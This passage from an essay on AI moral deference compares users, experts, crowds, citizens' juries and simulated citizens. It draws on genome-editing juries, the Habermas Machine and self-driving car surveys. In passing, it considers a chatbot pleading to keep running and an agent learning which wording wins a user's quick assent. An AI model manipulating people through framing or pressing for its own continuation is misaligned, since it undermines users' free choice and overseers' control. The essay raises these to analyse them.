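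The theorem is no reason to prefer citizens to experts either. Eleven independent ethicists with an *r* of 0.7 would be right 92% of the time, less often than 101 citizens at 0.6. But 101 such ethicists would do better than either group. The theorem also doesn't apply to indeterminate questions. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, people who want the public to decide because there may be no moral facts can't easily argue that the public is good at finding them.

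### What discussion adds to a vote

A vote counts the judgments people already have, but discussion can change what they are judging. Suppose one of the 101 members works in a hospice and has seen many families regret what they threw away in the first month. If she tells the others before they vote, her experience can affect every ballot instead of only her own. Members may also think of an option they weren't offered, or discover that two people who both favour deletion have incompatible reasons.

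Discussion also weakens the independence that the theorem requires, because it can spread mistakes as easily as facts. Suppose it raises everyone's *r* from 0.6 to 0.7, but half the time the whole group follows one persuasive member, who is also right 70% of the time. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 85% of cases, compared with 98% if they had voted without talking. If they had started with an *r* of 0.4 and discussion had still raised it to 0.7, the majority's chance of being right would have risen from 2% to 85%. Discussion is therefore most valuable when people start out misled, provided that it corrects them.

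### Citizens' juries on genome editing

Two citizens' juries have considered whether anyone should edit human genes in ways that later generations would inherit, a question about as new as the chatbot's. Such editing stopped being hypothetical in 2018, when the world learned that twins had been born from embryos that the scientist He Jiankui had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

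*Genome editing formulating an Australian community response* describes a jury of 23 people that met in Canberra in June 2021. Its organisers first interviewed 31 people to find out what positions the public held, then chose jurors who reflected those positions as well as the country's demographics. Over four days, the jurors heard from seven experts and drew up recommendations on when human genome editing might be acceptable. Most wanted to restrict it to relieving suffering, improving quality of life and reducing childhood deaths. They thought heritable editing should wait for more research and more public discussion.

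These views largely matched what scientific and policy bodies had already published. Perhaps informed people tend to reach the same conclusions, or perhaps the jurors absorbed those conclusions from the experts who briefed them. The organisers also surveyed 21 people who didn't attend. Comparing them with the jurors can show whether the event changed opinions, but not which explanation is right.

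The jury could not fit in research on human embryos, one of the hardest questions, so the organisers returned to it in interviews and an online forum. A majority supported such research in principle, but some jurors would not accept creating embryos for it under any conditions.

The British jury met near Cambridge for four days in September 2022. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) gives a day-by-day account. All 21 jurors had a genetic condition or a close relative with one. The organisers chose them partly at random from 95 eligible volunteers and paid each £800. The jurors had to say whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. The organisers assumed that editing would one day work perfectly, so the jury could concentrate on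 the ethics.

The jurors spent the first two days with witnesses, who included a doctor, a Christian ethicist, an Islamic scholar and a bioethicist who argued against editing. At the end of the second day, 16 voted yes, 2 voted no and 3 didn't know. The final vote two days later was 17 to 4.

In Wellcome Connecting Science's *Citizens' jury votes for government to begin serious discussion*, the project leader says people's views shifted over the four days. The totals hardly moved between the jury's two votes, although some changes may have cancelled each other out. The jury didn't vote before it heard the evidence, so the totals can't show how much the witnesses changed jurors' minds.

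The jury's 15 recommendations add a lot of detail to the vote that a poll of the same 21 people would have missed. They would allow editing only when there is no alternative and the condition meets a clear standard of seriousness. The jury also said that the health service should offer editing to everyone who qualifies, and that nobody should suffer for having used or refused it.

It would also have missed how unsure some jurors were about what they wanted. One said that at 16, just after the diagnosis, they would have wanted to be rid of the condition. Now nearly 50, they wouldn't remove it, but they might feel differently a week before their next operation.

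The two juries weren't independent. Jackie Leach Scully, the bioethicist who argued against editing, also spoke to the Australian jury, according to UNSW's *The Australian Citizens' Jury on Genome Editing*. Nicole Curato, a political sociologist, worked on the Australian project and led the outside evaluation of the British one. Any agreement between the juries is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with separate organisers and witnesses.

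Both were also steps toward a worldwide body. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, a 2020 article in *Science*, proposed an assembly of lay citizens to inform global rules. It was to have at least 100 members, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Call for a Citizens' Assembly to Help Govern Genome Editing*. In November 2022, Participedia, a database of public participation projects, still listed the assembly as a proposal. Dryzek (2025), in *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, was still drawing lessons for organising such deliberation. The assembly doesn't appear to have met by October 2026.

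Distance is probably not the main obstacle. In 2026, 105 people from more than 60 countries met by video twice a week for seven weeks in a global assembly on food and climate. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* explains that the organisers used an algorithm to pick points on a world map and recruited people from those places. The assembly produced 22 calls to action, and Democracy Without Borders (2026) followed several of the members.

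### Who sets the agenda?

The organisers of an assembly choose its question and its witnesses, so they may influence the answer. After their first vote, some of the British jurors objected that the word "any" in the question made it hard to say no. Their objection was reasonable, since someone who would allow editing in one very rare case should answer yes. The Australian jury had to say under what conditions editing might be acceptable, which encouraged its members to look for such conditions.

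Organisers also influence the discussion while it is under way. The British jurors had spent two days building a map of the issues on a wall, and the lead facilitators rearranged it overnight to direct attention to things the UK government could control. The *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* (Curato, Parry and van Dijk, 2023) describes a similar intervention. Jurors from ethnic minorities were struggling to interest the others in unequal access to healthcare, so the organisers raised the subject with the whole group themselves, which may well have been fair but was not neutral.

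Defenders of assemblies usually argue that the framing is at least public. In the British case, an oversight group checked the question and the witnesses for bias, jurors argued openly about the wording and added conditions that went beyond it, and outside evaluators published their criticisms. The son doesn't have this protection when an agent asks him a question he hasn't seen before. But the protection is limited, since the oversight group's members came from organisations that already worked on health, genetics or bioethics, and Curato was also helping to lead the planned global assembly.

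Several small juries would be a better safeguard than one large one, because each could have its own organisers, wording and witnesses. Suppose three juries each have the 0.74 chance of being right given in the table, and the errors in their briefings are independent. The majority of the three is then right about 83% of the time. No single assembly whose members share a briefing could achieve that, whatever its size. If the juries disagreed, the government would also learn that the answer might depend on the briefing.

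### People who can't take part

The British organisers chose 24 jurors, but three fell ill just before the event. All three were Black British and had sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia, and the organisers couldn't find similar replacements in time. The jury therefore lost some of the people with most at stake to the kind of illness it had met to discuss. Some jurors also wanted to hear from people with intellectual disabilities. The children whose genes parents might one day edit couldn't attend, and neither could their descendants.

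To address the first kind of absence, Dryzek recommends that organisers recruit extra people who hold marginal views, since a random sample of a few dozen may include only one of them or none. Members can also speak for others. One British juror felt she had to represent her child, who had died. But Curato and colleagues report that some jurors didn't dare take a break in case nobody else raised the concerns they felt responsible for.

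People who don't exist yet can't brief an assembly, but the assembly can partly make up for this by setting a date to review its rule and preferring options that a later assembly could reverse. The preference for reversible options is another reason to store the chatbot, but it doesn't help with gene editing, because a person has an edited gene for life and may pass it on.

The assembly on chatbots could appoint somebody to speak for the chatbot, but that person would have little evidence of its interests. An advocate for crabs can point to what crabs avoid. The chatbot's request is weaker evidence, because the chatbot is imitating a woman who presumably wanted to live.

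### Birch's citizens' panels

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a procedure for deciding how to treat beings that might be sentient, or able to have experiences that feel good or bad. His examples include crabs, people with severe brain injuries, lab-grown brain tissue and AI systems. Under his proposal, experts would first judge whether the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility. If it does, a citizens' panel advised by the experts would decide which precautions are proportionate to the risk.

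The panel judges precautions rather than voting on whether a crab feels pain. It considers whether a precaution is permissible in principle, would reduce the risk enough, goes no further than it needs to, and is consistent with how society treats comparable risks. Birch gives this job to citizens because the answers depend on how people weigh possible suffering against other things they care about, and scientists have no special authority on that.

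This seems a sensible way to handle the chatbot. Ordinary people can decide whether avoiding a possible wrong justifies a 90-day delay, even though nobody can say whether the chatbot suffers. The panel's authority comes from being informed and representative, so the proposal doesn't depend on the jury theorem or require every member to have an *r* above 0.5.

The difficulty comes earlier, when the experts decide whether the being is a candidate for sentience. Birch warns that an AI trained on human writing can reproduce the behaviour that would normally count as evidence of feeling, which he calls the gaming problem. Experts could therefore disagree about the chatbot, and the panel would need to know what to do if they did. A panel may also prefer precautions that require little sacrifice from its members. For example, people who eat crab would vote on how to treat crabs, and the crabs would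 bear the consequences of a mistake.

### Public input at AI companies

AI companies have tried quicker ways of collecting public judgments. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants in the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, voted online on short statements and could add their own. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a list of principles and trained a small model on it. About half of the list's content overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The model showed less social bias on a standard test and was no worse at language or mathematics.

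The experiment showed that a company could train a model on rules from the public. But the participants heard no witnesses and had no real discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, say that such platforms may miss the reasoning behind people's views because they work with separate statements and votes. Broad principles also leave hard cases unresolved. Nearly everyone could agree that an AI should be respectful, but that would not settle whether the agent should delete the chatbot.

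In 2025, OpenAI similarly asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec and changed some of the text as a result. This was also a survey, and OpenAI decided which changes to accept.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer et al., 2026) argues that the public should have a say at many points in an AI system's development, beginning with whether to build it at all. An assembly could consider whether companies should sell chatbots that imitate the dead and plead to keep running. Its answer might spare many families the decision the son faced, whereas a rule about deletion only helps once the chatbot exists.

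### Can an AI lead the discussion without framing it?

The best-known attempt to speed up deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement by giving reasons. The system takes the written opinions of a small group and tries to produce a statement that every member can accept.

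Each member first writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election. Members see the leading statements, choose one and write criticisms of it. The system uses the criticisms to draft new versions, and the members choose again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

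In the experiments, members endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the system, say it represented majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers in the first round but gave minorities too much weight after the criticisms. By contrast, Enríquez and colleagues note that summaries by language models often under-represent minority views.

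The framing problem returns in a milder form than when the agent questions the son. Members write down their opinions before seeing any of the machine's text, and they can reject its wording. But the machine still writes the sentences they choose between, and it selects wording by predicting what they will approve. According to Tessler and colleagues, this selection step contributed most to the statements' popularity. An agent that learned which question gets a quick "yes" from the son would exploit the same kind of prediction.

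A popular statement can also avoid the question. Everyone on the chatbot assembly might endorse "families should treat these chatbots with respect and talk before doing anything permanent", but the agent would still have no guidance for a family that talks and disagrees. Human committees write such statements too, but a system trained to maximise endorsement has a stronger incentive to write them.

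A drop in disagreement is also hard to interpret. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale after a short conversation with an AI. The person may have reconsidered, or may be tired, or may be deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative.

The developers also have to choose how to count people. Work on an earlier version of the system compared two methods, weighting everyone equally and counting only the person who liked a statement least. If 90 members of the assembly see the chatbot as property and 10 see it as a person, these methods could produce very different statements. The method should therefore be settled before the discussion starts, preferably not by the developer alone. The organisers could then give the same opinions to two mediators built on different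 models. If the two drafts differ on whether the agent may delete the only copy, at least one mediator has added something that wasn't in the opinions.

### When the agent needs an answer now

An agent told to delete a file needs an answer in seconds, but the British jury took four days, after months of preparation. Tessler and colleagues mention a 20-year American consultation on the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which experts and patients praised for its fairness.

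The natural reply is to hold the assembly in advance. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for personal data, where it is often impossible to ask everyone for consent when a device records them. An assembly of people like them would decide beforehand which uses are acceptable and under what conditions. The agent could likewise look up the assembly's rule on chatbots of the dead and apply it immediately.

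This works for questions that somebody has foreseen. But suppose the mother is alive and has severe dementia, and the chatbot imitates her as she used to be. The agent would have to judge whether the rule covers this case, so it would again be choosing between analogies. It could store a copy and report the case to a standing assembly, which would be slow but do little harm to anyone. An agent running a power grid couldn't wait for the assembly's answer.

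AI mediation can save some time on summarising and drafting. Enríquez and colleagues doubt that it can shorten the rest of the deliberation, because people need time to understand each other's views and revise their own. If they are right, a 15-minute session on an unsettled question may record only participants' first impressions, even if the resulting paragraph is well written.

### Simulated citizens

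A developer could avoid the delay by simulating the assembly: describing 101 imaginary people to a language model, having them debate, and giving the agent the result within minutes. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which AI agents interview real or simulated people and then deliberate for them.

One of their experiments used the question of how to govern large swarms of AI agents, which is about as unsettled as the chatbot question. The researchers ran 1,000 discussions in which agents represented simulated people with varied backgrounds. Every discussion ended as early as the rules allowed because the agents already agreed. The British jurors were still divided after four days, and some had been in tears. Quick agreement among simulated citizens is therefore poor evidence that real citizens would agree.

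To create disagreement, the researchers had the agents divide a budget between four priorities. Across 5,947 discussions, a simulated person's preferences influenced the result more if their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative or spoke later. Which language model the agent used also mattered. None of these factors has anything to do with who was right. Developers can remove some of these advantages by fixing message length and speaking order, but people who learn how to instruct their agents could find others.

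The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three ways of dividing such a budget. Their average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.6 when they joined a discussion with AI agents themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. They also revised their preferences slightly more when they took part than when an agent represented them (by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9). These results don't show which process produced better policies. But if an assembly is meant to get people to reconsider their views, it does so slightly less when agents represent them, and not at all when the people are only simulated.

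Simulated citizens also tend to make the same errors. If 1,000 of them gave answers with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average would be about as informative as the average of two independent answers. The correlation may well be higher when they all run on one model. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted toward the underlying model's own views as they debated.

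Developers can compare simulated answers to a familiar question with surveys of real people and correct the model. On a new question there is no survey, and the model has learned only from what people wrote before the question came up. The model can probably predict what a Catholic grandmother would say about abortion. It has much less evidence of what she would say about a talking likeness of her husband, and she may not know herself until she has encountered one.

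Before the real assembly meets, a developer could still test a draft rule on 1,000 simulated families and look for situations the rule doesn't cover, such as that of the mother with dementia. The 101 members could then spend their four days on the difficult cases.

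## Users, experts and the public on whom a self-driving car should spare

In the 2010s, there was something close to a comparison of what users, experts and a large public said about how an automated car should act when it can't avoid harming someone. Nobody has asked all three groups the chatbot question and compared their answers.

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a similar case, in which a driver can't stop in time and will kill somebody whether he steers left, steers right or goes straight on. Kohler thought a court certainly shouldn't punish the driver for his choice. But that driver had a fraction of a second to react, and the court would judge him afterwards. A programmer decides in advance, with plenty of time to think, for every car that runs the software. Traffic law had never had to specify what that decision should be.

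### Prospective users

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys of Americans in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In one survey, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in another survey, of 451 people, approval averaged only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

People were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. In a survey, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths, though participants still rated the sacrifice as moral.

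They didn't want a law to impose it either. Among the 393 people in the last survey, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each buyer is tempted to choose a car that makes the roads worse by the buyer's own standards. A law could prevent that, but they warn that it might lead to more deaths than it prevented if it put people off automated cars. For example, switching to automated cars might save 900 lives a year, and making those cars minimise deaths in unavoidable crashes might save another 5. Delaying the switch by only two days would then lead to about as many deaths as the law would prevent in a year.

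The participants were imagining cars that nobody could buy yet, and the researchers say these attitudes may not last. But the surveys also show why deferring to users is difficult. The same person gives one answer about what is moral, another about what to buy and a third about what the law should require. These answers don't contradict each other, since someone can admire people who give away half their income and still keep all of their own. A developer that defers to users therefore has to choose which answer to follow, and one that sells cars will probably follow the answer about buying.

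### Letting the owner choose

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed letting the passenger decide, using a dial with three settings. The altruistic setting favours people outside the car, the egoistic one favours the passengers, and the impartial one counts everyone equally. If the passenger isn't in danger, the dial has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

Their case for the dial is partly legal. A driver who stays on course to save his own life can often plead necessity, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer is in no danger, so he probably could not use the same defence for writing software that does this. With the dial, the passenger, whose own life is at stake, makes the choice. He might still have to pay compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting.

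Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. Suppose a passenger gives her own life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's 0.4. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing her, and staying on course has a 0.9 chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted harms are

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving, and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course,

so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would hit him. An impartial car would still have swerved.

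Contissa and colleagues discuss Gogoll and Müller's objection that personal settings would produce results nobody wants. In a crash where either one passenger or ten pedestrians must die, ten people die if every car is egoistic and one dies if every car is impartial. Someone who didn't know which of the eleven they would be should prefer impartial cars. But an owner's setting only controls crashes in which the owner is the passenger, and in those crashes the egoistic setting is always safer for the owner.

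*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or compulsory. That would spare everyone an unpleasant choice, but a car with no setting still does something when it can't stop in time. If it brakes in its lane, whoever is in front of it bears the risk, and the engineers can foresee that.

### The public at large

Some of the same researchers then surveyed a far larger public through a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that the site collected from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw pictures of two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident, one if the car swerved and one if it didn't, and clicked on the one they preferred. Each outcome killed one to five characters, who could include babies, doctors, criminals and dogs.

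Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, so visitors saved the younger characters in roughly three out of four such choices. They also showed weaker preferences for women over men, athletic people over overweight ones, and people of high social status over those of low status.

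Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found that preferences fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" one that includes Latin America and France. Participants from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A car that followed local opinion would have to change its priorities when it drove from France into Germany.

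Forty million answers make random error tiny, but they don't correct a bias that most visitors share. People chose to visit the site, and Awad and colleagues say they are probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy group most interested in driverless cars. The researchers say policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word on what societies want, but they think a government that refuses to favour children should be ready to explain why, because there will be a backlash when an automated car kills a child to save an adult.

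### The German ethics commission

By then Germany's transport minister had already appointed a group of experts, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which first met in September 2016 and reported the following June. A former constitutional judge chaired it. The other 13 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation.

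Some of the commission's 20 rules match what the public said, such as the rule that cars should accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. But the commission took the opposite view from the public on personal features. Its ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

The commission found it harder to say whether numbers should count. It refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others, in line with a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court against sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims. But the commission said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The difference is that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk equally for every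 road user, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify in advance.

This reasoning works only if the program lowers everyone's risk equally. A rule that minimises deaths may not do that, because someone who usually walks alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who travels by bus. When several people are already in immediate danger, the commission thought it reasonable to choose the option in which the fewest people die, but its members couldn't fully agree and asked for further study.

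They were also unwilling to make passengers sacrifice themselves, writing that nobody has a duty to die for others. But they also wrote that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who had no part in it. It isn't obvious how these two principles apply to a car that must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians, a case that 76% of people in the American survey found fairly clear.

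### What a third option changed

The public and the commission seemed to disagree sharply about personal features. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this was because visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose a victim and couldn't say that the car should ignore such features.

They tested this on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations. Half the participants had to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

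Because people were randomly assigned a version, the two figures can be combined. At least 85.6% of people (87.7 + 97.9 − 100) would save the women if forced to choose, but would prefer the car to ignore gender. For them, choosing the women was probably little more than a tiebreaker. About 80% also chose to treat children and elderly people equally, although the Moral Machine had found a strong preference for the young.

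In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third didn't. Bigman and Gray could equally have offered a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. A second study by Bigman and Gray supports part of this criticism. In it, 843 Americans could choose a car that decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The share choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower on half the questions. It was still 92.6% for gender, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

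The reply also used unpublished data. After their 13 decisions, visitors to the Moral Machine could adjust a slider for each factor, leaving it in the middle if they wanted equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the middle was the most common position for gender and fitness, but not for age. People's slider settings clearly differed from their earlier choices only on social status. They had tended to save executives over homeless people, but said the car should treat the two equally.

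The slider result for age is weaker than it looks. Each slider started roughly where the person's earlier answers implied it should be, so it already favoured children for anyone who had just saved several. The people using the sliders were also the same self-selected visitors. On the other hand, Bigman and Gray's participants answered one abstract question about age, and it is easy to endorse equality when no particular child is in front of the car.

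Awad and colleagues suggest that the two methods may bring out different parts of fragmented, unsettled preferences. This agrees with the earlier evidence that people often construct a preference as they answer. It is fairly safe to say that most people want cars to ignore gender and status, but any claim about what the public wants on age must also state how people were asked.

### Did anyone settle the question?

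Deliberative bodies have contributed the least. Around 2019, the French organisation Missions Publiques coordinated day-long citizens' debates on driverless mobility in several countries. These covered driverless travel in general and don't seem to have produced a rule on whom a car should spare. So nobody knows whether citizens who heard witnesses and talked for several days would side with the commission on age. The commission deliberated in five plenary meetings and a session with outside experts, but its members were not chosen by lot.

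Germany followed the experts. In August 2017, the government adopted an action plan to implement their rules, as the law firm Bird & Bird reported in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. A 2021 act then required self-driving cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal features. The act has no rule on whether the system should save the larger group.

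Manufacturers have mostly avoided taking a position. In 2016 a Mercedes manager said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Daimler, Mercedes's parent company, then said neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. No large manufacturer appears to sell a car that lets users choose whom it should protect, and no regulator appears to have required cars to favour the young. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in American and Chinese cities without any general agreement on whom they should spare in a crash.

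One explanation is that the researchers asked the wrong question. The commission said that engineers should above all prevent such situations, and that nobody can program a car's response to a real dilemma in a way that is beyond ethical dispute, because too much depends on the details. The Moral Machine's scenarios also specified exactly who everyone was and who would die, while a real car has to work with blurred shapes and probabilities.

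This is a good objection to asking about doctors and criminals. It is a weaker objection to asking how to divide risk between people inside and outside the car, because that question comes up on ordinary journeys. If a car moves away from a cyclist and closer to an oncoming lorry, it makes the cyclist safer and its passengers less safe. In nearly all such cases nobody dies, but over millions of journeys the chosen distance will affect who is killed. The users' surveys are relevant to this question but did not settle it. Germany settled the use of personal features by law, and most of the public would probably agree with that law on gender and status.

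### How the four kinds of respondent compare

The table draws on this case and on the earlier sections' studies of users, experts and assemblies. "Evidence" means that data or a documented case supports the entry, and "argument" means that only reasoning does.

| | Users | Experts | Crowds | Deliberative bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Unknown; they know their own circumstances best (argument) | Good on facts, but unproven on what to do (argument) | High only if most people lean the right way and err independently (argument) | Higher if discussion corrects shared mistakes (argument) |
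| Resistance to framing | Low; wording and an AI's approval both shift answers (evidence) | Low for philosophers answering alone (evidence) | Low; a third option reversed the result on gender (evidence) | Probably higher, since members can challenge the question (argument) |
| Coverage of those affected | Poor; buyers favour cars that protect buyers (evidence) | Poor; the commission had a motorists' club but no pedestrians' group (evidence) | Wide but self-selected (evidence) | Good for adults who can attend, poor for the ill and for children (evidence) |
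| Speed | Seconds, though not during a crash (argument) | About nine months for the commission (evidence) | Over two years from the website's launch to published results (evidence) | Four days plus months of preparation for the British jury (evidence) |
| Legitimacy | Strong for their own risks, weak for other people's (argument) | Weak until a legislature adopts the advice (argument) | Weak; people click without giving reasons or hearing others (argument) | Probably the strongest, if people trust the organisers (argument) |

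The reliability entries rest on argument because, as with the chatbot, there are no correct answers to check anyone against. But researchers could test part of legitimacy. They could show people a rule those people dislike, tell some that experts wrote it and others that an assembly did, and ask whether they would accept it. Bonnefon and colleagues showed that people resist a law on passenger sacrifice, but didn't vary who made it.

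The favourable entries for assemblies also call for some caution. Users, philosophers and crowds look susceptible to framing partly because researchers have tested them for it. Nobody has given two assemblies the same witnesses but different wordings of this question, and assemblies might prove susceptible too.

### Dividing the work

Users, experts and the public each have weaknesses as respondents, so it is natural to combine their input. Steingrüber and Baum divide rule-making into three steps: identify the reasons that matter for a decision, measure how strong they are, and combine them into a verdict. Experts could take some steps and the public others, or they could share a step. For example, the public could list the reasons, and experts could add any it missed or veto any it shouldn't use.

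The public could easily list considerations for self-driving cars such as the number of people in danger, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. Engineers would add how likely each person is to die and how well the sensors can tell a child from a short adult. The German commission in effect vetoed age. Such a veto is powerful because the public then weighs only the remaining considerations and can't bring age back, however strongly people feel about children. The commission could at least appeal to a constitution that protects human dignity, while an expert relying only on personal conviction would have a much weaker claim to a veto.

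The public could judge how strong the reasons are, much as Birch's citizens' panels would. The weights a survey finds depend partly on its wording, so it is sensible to ask in several ways and keep the preferences that appear each time. The preference for saving more lives was strong in the Moral Machine and on the sliders, and the question about it was the only one of Bigman and Gray's eight on which equal treatment wasn't the most common answer. The preference for saving women disappeared when people had the option not to express one. The preference for saving the young appeared with some methods but not others, so an assembly could spend most of its time on that question.

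Even weights that pass this test may not fit a new situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine asking people about a car in a narrow tunnel that must either run over three pedestrians or kill its passenger by hitting the wall. People say it should hit the wall. A real car then encounters a slightly wider tunnel, where it could scrape along the side and perhaps injure both the passenger and the nearest pedestrian. The respondents never considered that option, and if they had, they might no longer think the passenger has to die.

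The formula for combining the reasons can decide the case, even though choosing it looks like a technical job for engineers. Suppose that swerving gives a car's one passenger a 0.5 chance of dying, while staying on course gives each of three pedestrians a 0.2 chance. Everyone agrees on these figures and that all four lives count equally. If the rule is to minimise expected deaths, the car swerves, because 0.5 is less than 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the rule is to keep the highest risk to any one person as low as possible, the car stays on course, because 0.2 is less than 0.5. An assembly that settled only the reasons and their weights would therefore leave the decision to whoever chose the formula. It should at least see a few worked cases under each formula before it finishes.

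A legislature could also give users a limited role by setting a minimum level of protection for people outside the car and letting owners turn the dial only toward accepting more risk themselves. This respects an owner's authority over their own life, much as Betty respects Allan's. It also avoids the problem that Gogoll and Müller raised, since nobody could set their car to give others less protection than the minimum. Owners still shouldn't be able to accept that risk for a child in the back seat, so the car would need to detect who was on board.

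Steingrüber and Baum argue that an AI's built-in rules coerce its users only if they can't easily switch to another system, so a variety of systems would prevent coercion even if experts wrote the rules. A choice between cars, which a developer might say makes all this unnecessary, protects a buyer who dislikes one manufacturer's rule but not a pedestrian, who has no say in which make of car comes along. The sister is in much the same position, because she can't choose the agent her brother uses.

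Somebody must also decide who does which step. Steingrüber and Baum raise a similar problem for democratic procedures, which rest on assumptions that some of the people affected might reject, such as that every vote should count equally. In Germany, a minister appointed the commission and set its task, and elected politicians then decided what to do with its report. That made someone answerable for the division of work, but didn't show that it was right.

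The chatbot would be a harder test for such an arrangement. Everyone knew what a pedestrian's death would mean, so the new problem with the car was ranking familiar harms in advance. People couldn't start by ranking harms in the chatbot case, because they don't know whether its request to keep running is a reason at all.

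## What deference achieves when no answer is correct

Suppose again that everyone knows the chatbot imitating the mother feels nothing, so no further fact would settle whether the agent should keep it. The agent can store a copy for now, but if the son objects to the chatbot existing at all, that only postpones the choice.

When no answer is correct, the son, the professor and the 101 citizens can't be more accurate than a coin toss. A coin toss is also quick, favours neither sibling and isn't affected by the agent's wording. The agent therefore has reason to ask people only if they offer something a coin toss doesn't.

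### Legitimacy in place of proof

A developer who could prove that agents ought to keep such likenesses would be justified in building agents that refuse to delete them. Steingrüber and Baum argue that no such proof is available. People are uncertain about moral questions, and also about whether those questions have answers, whether the same answers hold for everyone, and whether anyone has a reliable way to find them. This leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic methods hope to fill it with a political justification. They argue that if everyone affected by a rule has had a say in it, they have a reason to accept it, even though nobody has shown that it is correct.

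Somebody has to justify the rule because it restricts what people can do. If an agent refuses to delete the likeness, the son can't use that agent to get rid of it, even though the agent hasn't ordered him to keep it. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an assistant that won't buy its user meat. They say that if this is coercion, the people who wrote the rules are coercing the user, and the AI is only their means.

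A political justification suits a question with no correct answer better than one whose answer is unknown. If there is a correct answer, a vote can get it wrong, and the losing side can fairly complain. Here the sister can't say that a vote to allow deletion got the answer wrong, only that she would have chosen differently. That is a weaker complaint if she had the same say as everyone else. But the majority can't promise that she will eventually see they were right, so a great deal depends on whether she accepts the procedure.

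She might not, since she could reasonably think the dead woman's children should have more say than strangers. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem: a vote can't justify its own rules. They also notice a tension in the democratic argument, which starts from people's deep uncertainty about morality yet relies on the claim that coercion needs a justification, without defending it. They suggest in reply that people can be surer of some moral claims than of others. That seems right, since the son and his sister could disagree completely about likenesses and still agree that nobody should force a choice on them without a reason.

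They also worry that people may agree only on principles too broad to decide a case. If the developer then adds the missing detail, the public will not have agreed to the part that decides the case.

### Could experts fill the gap?

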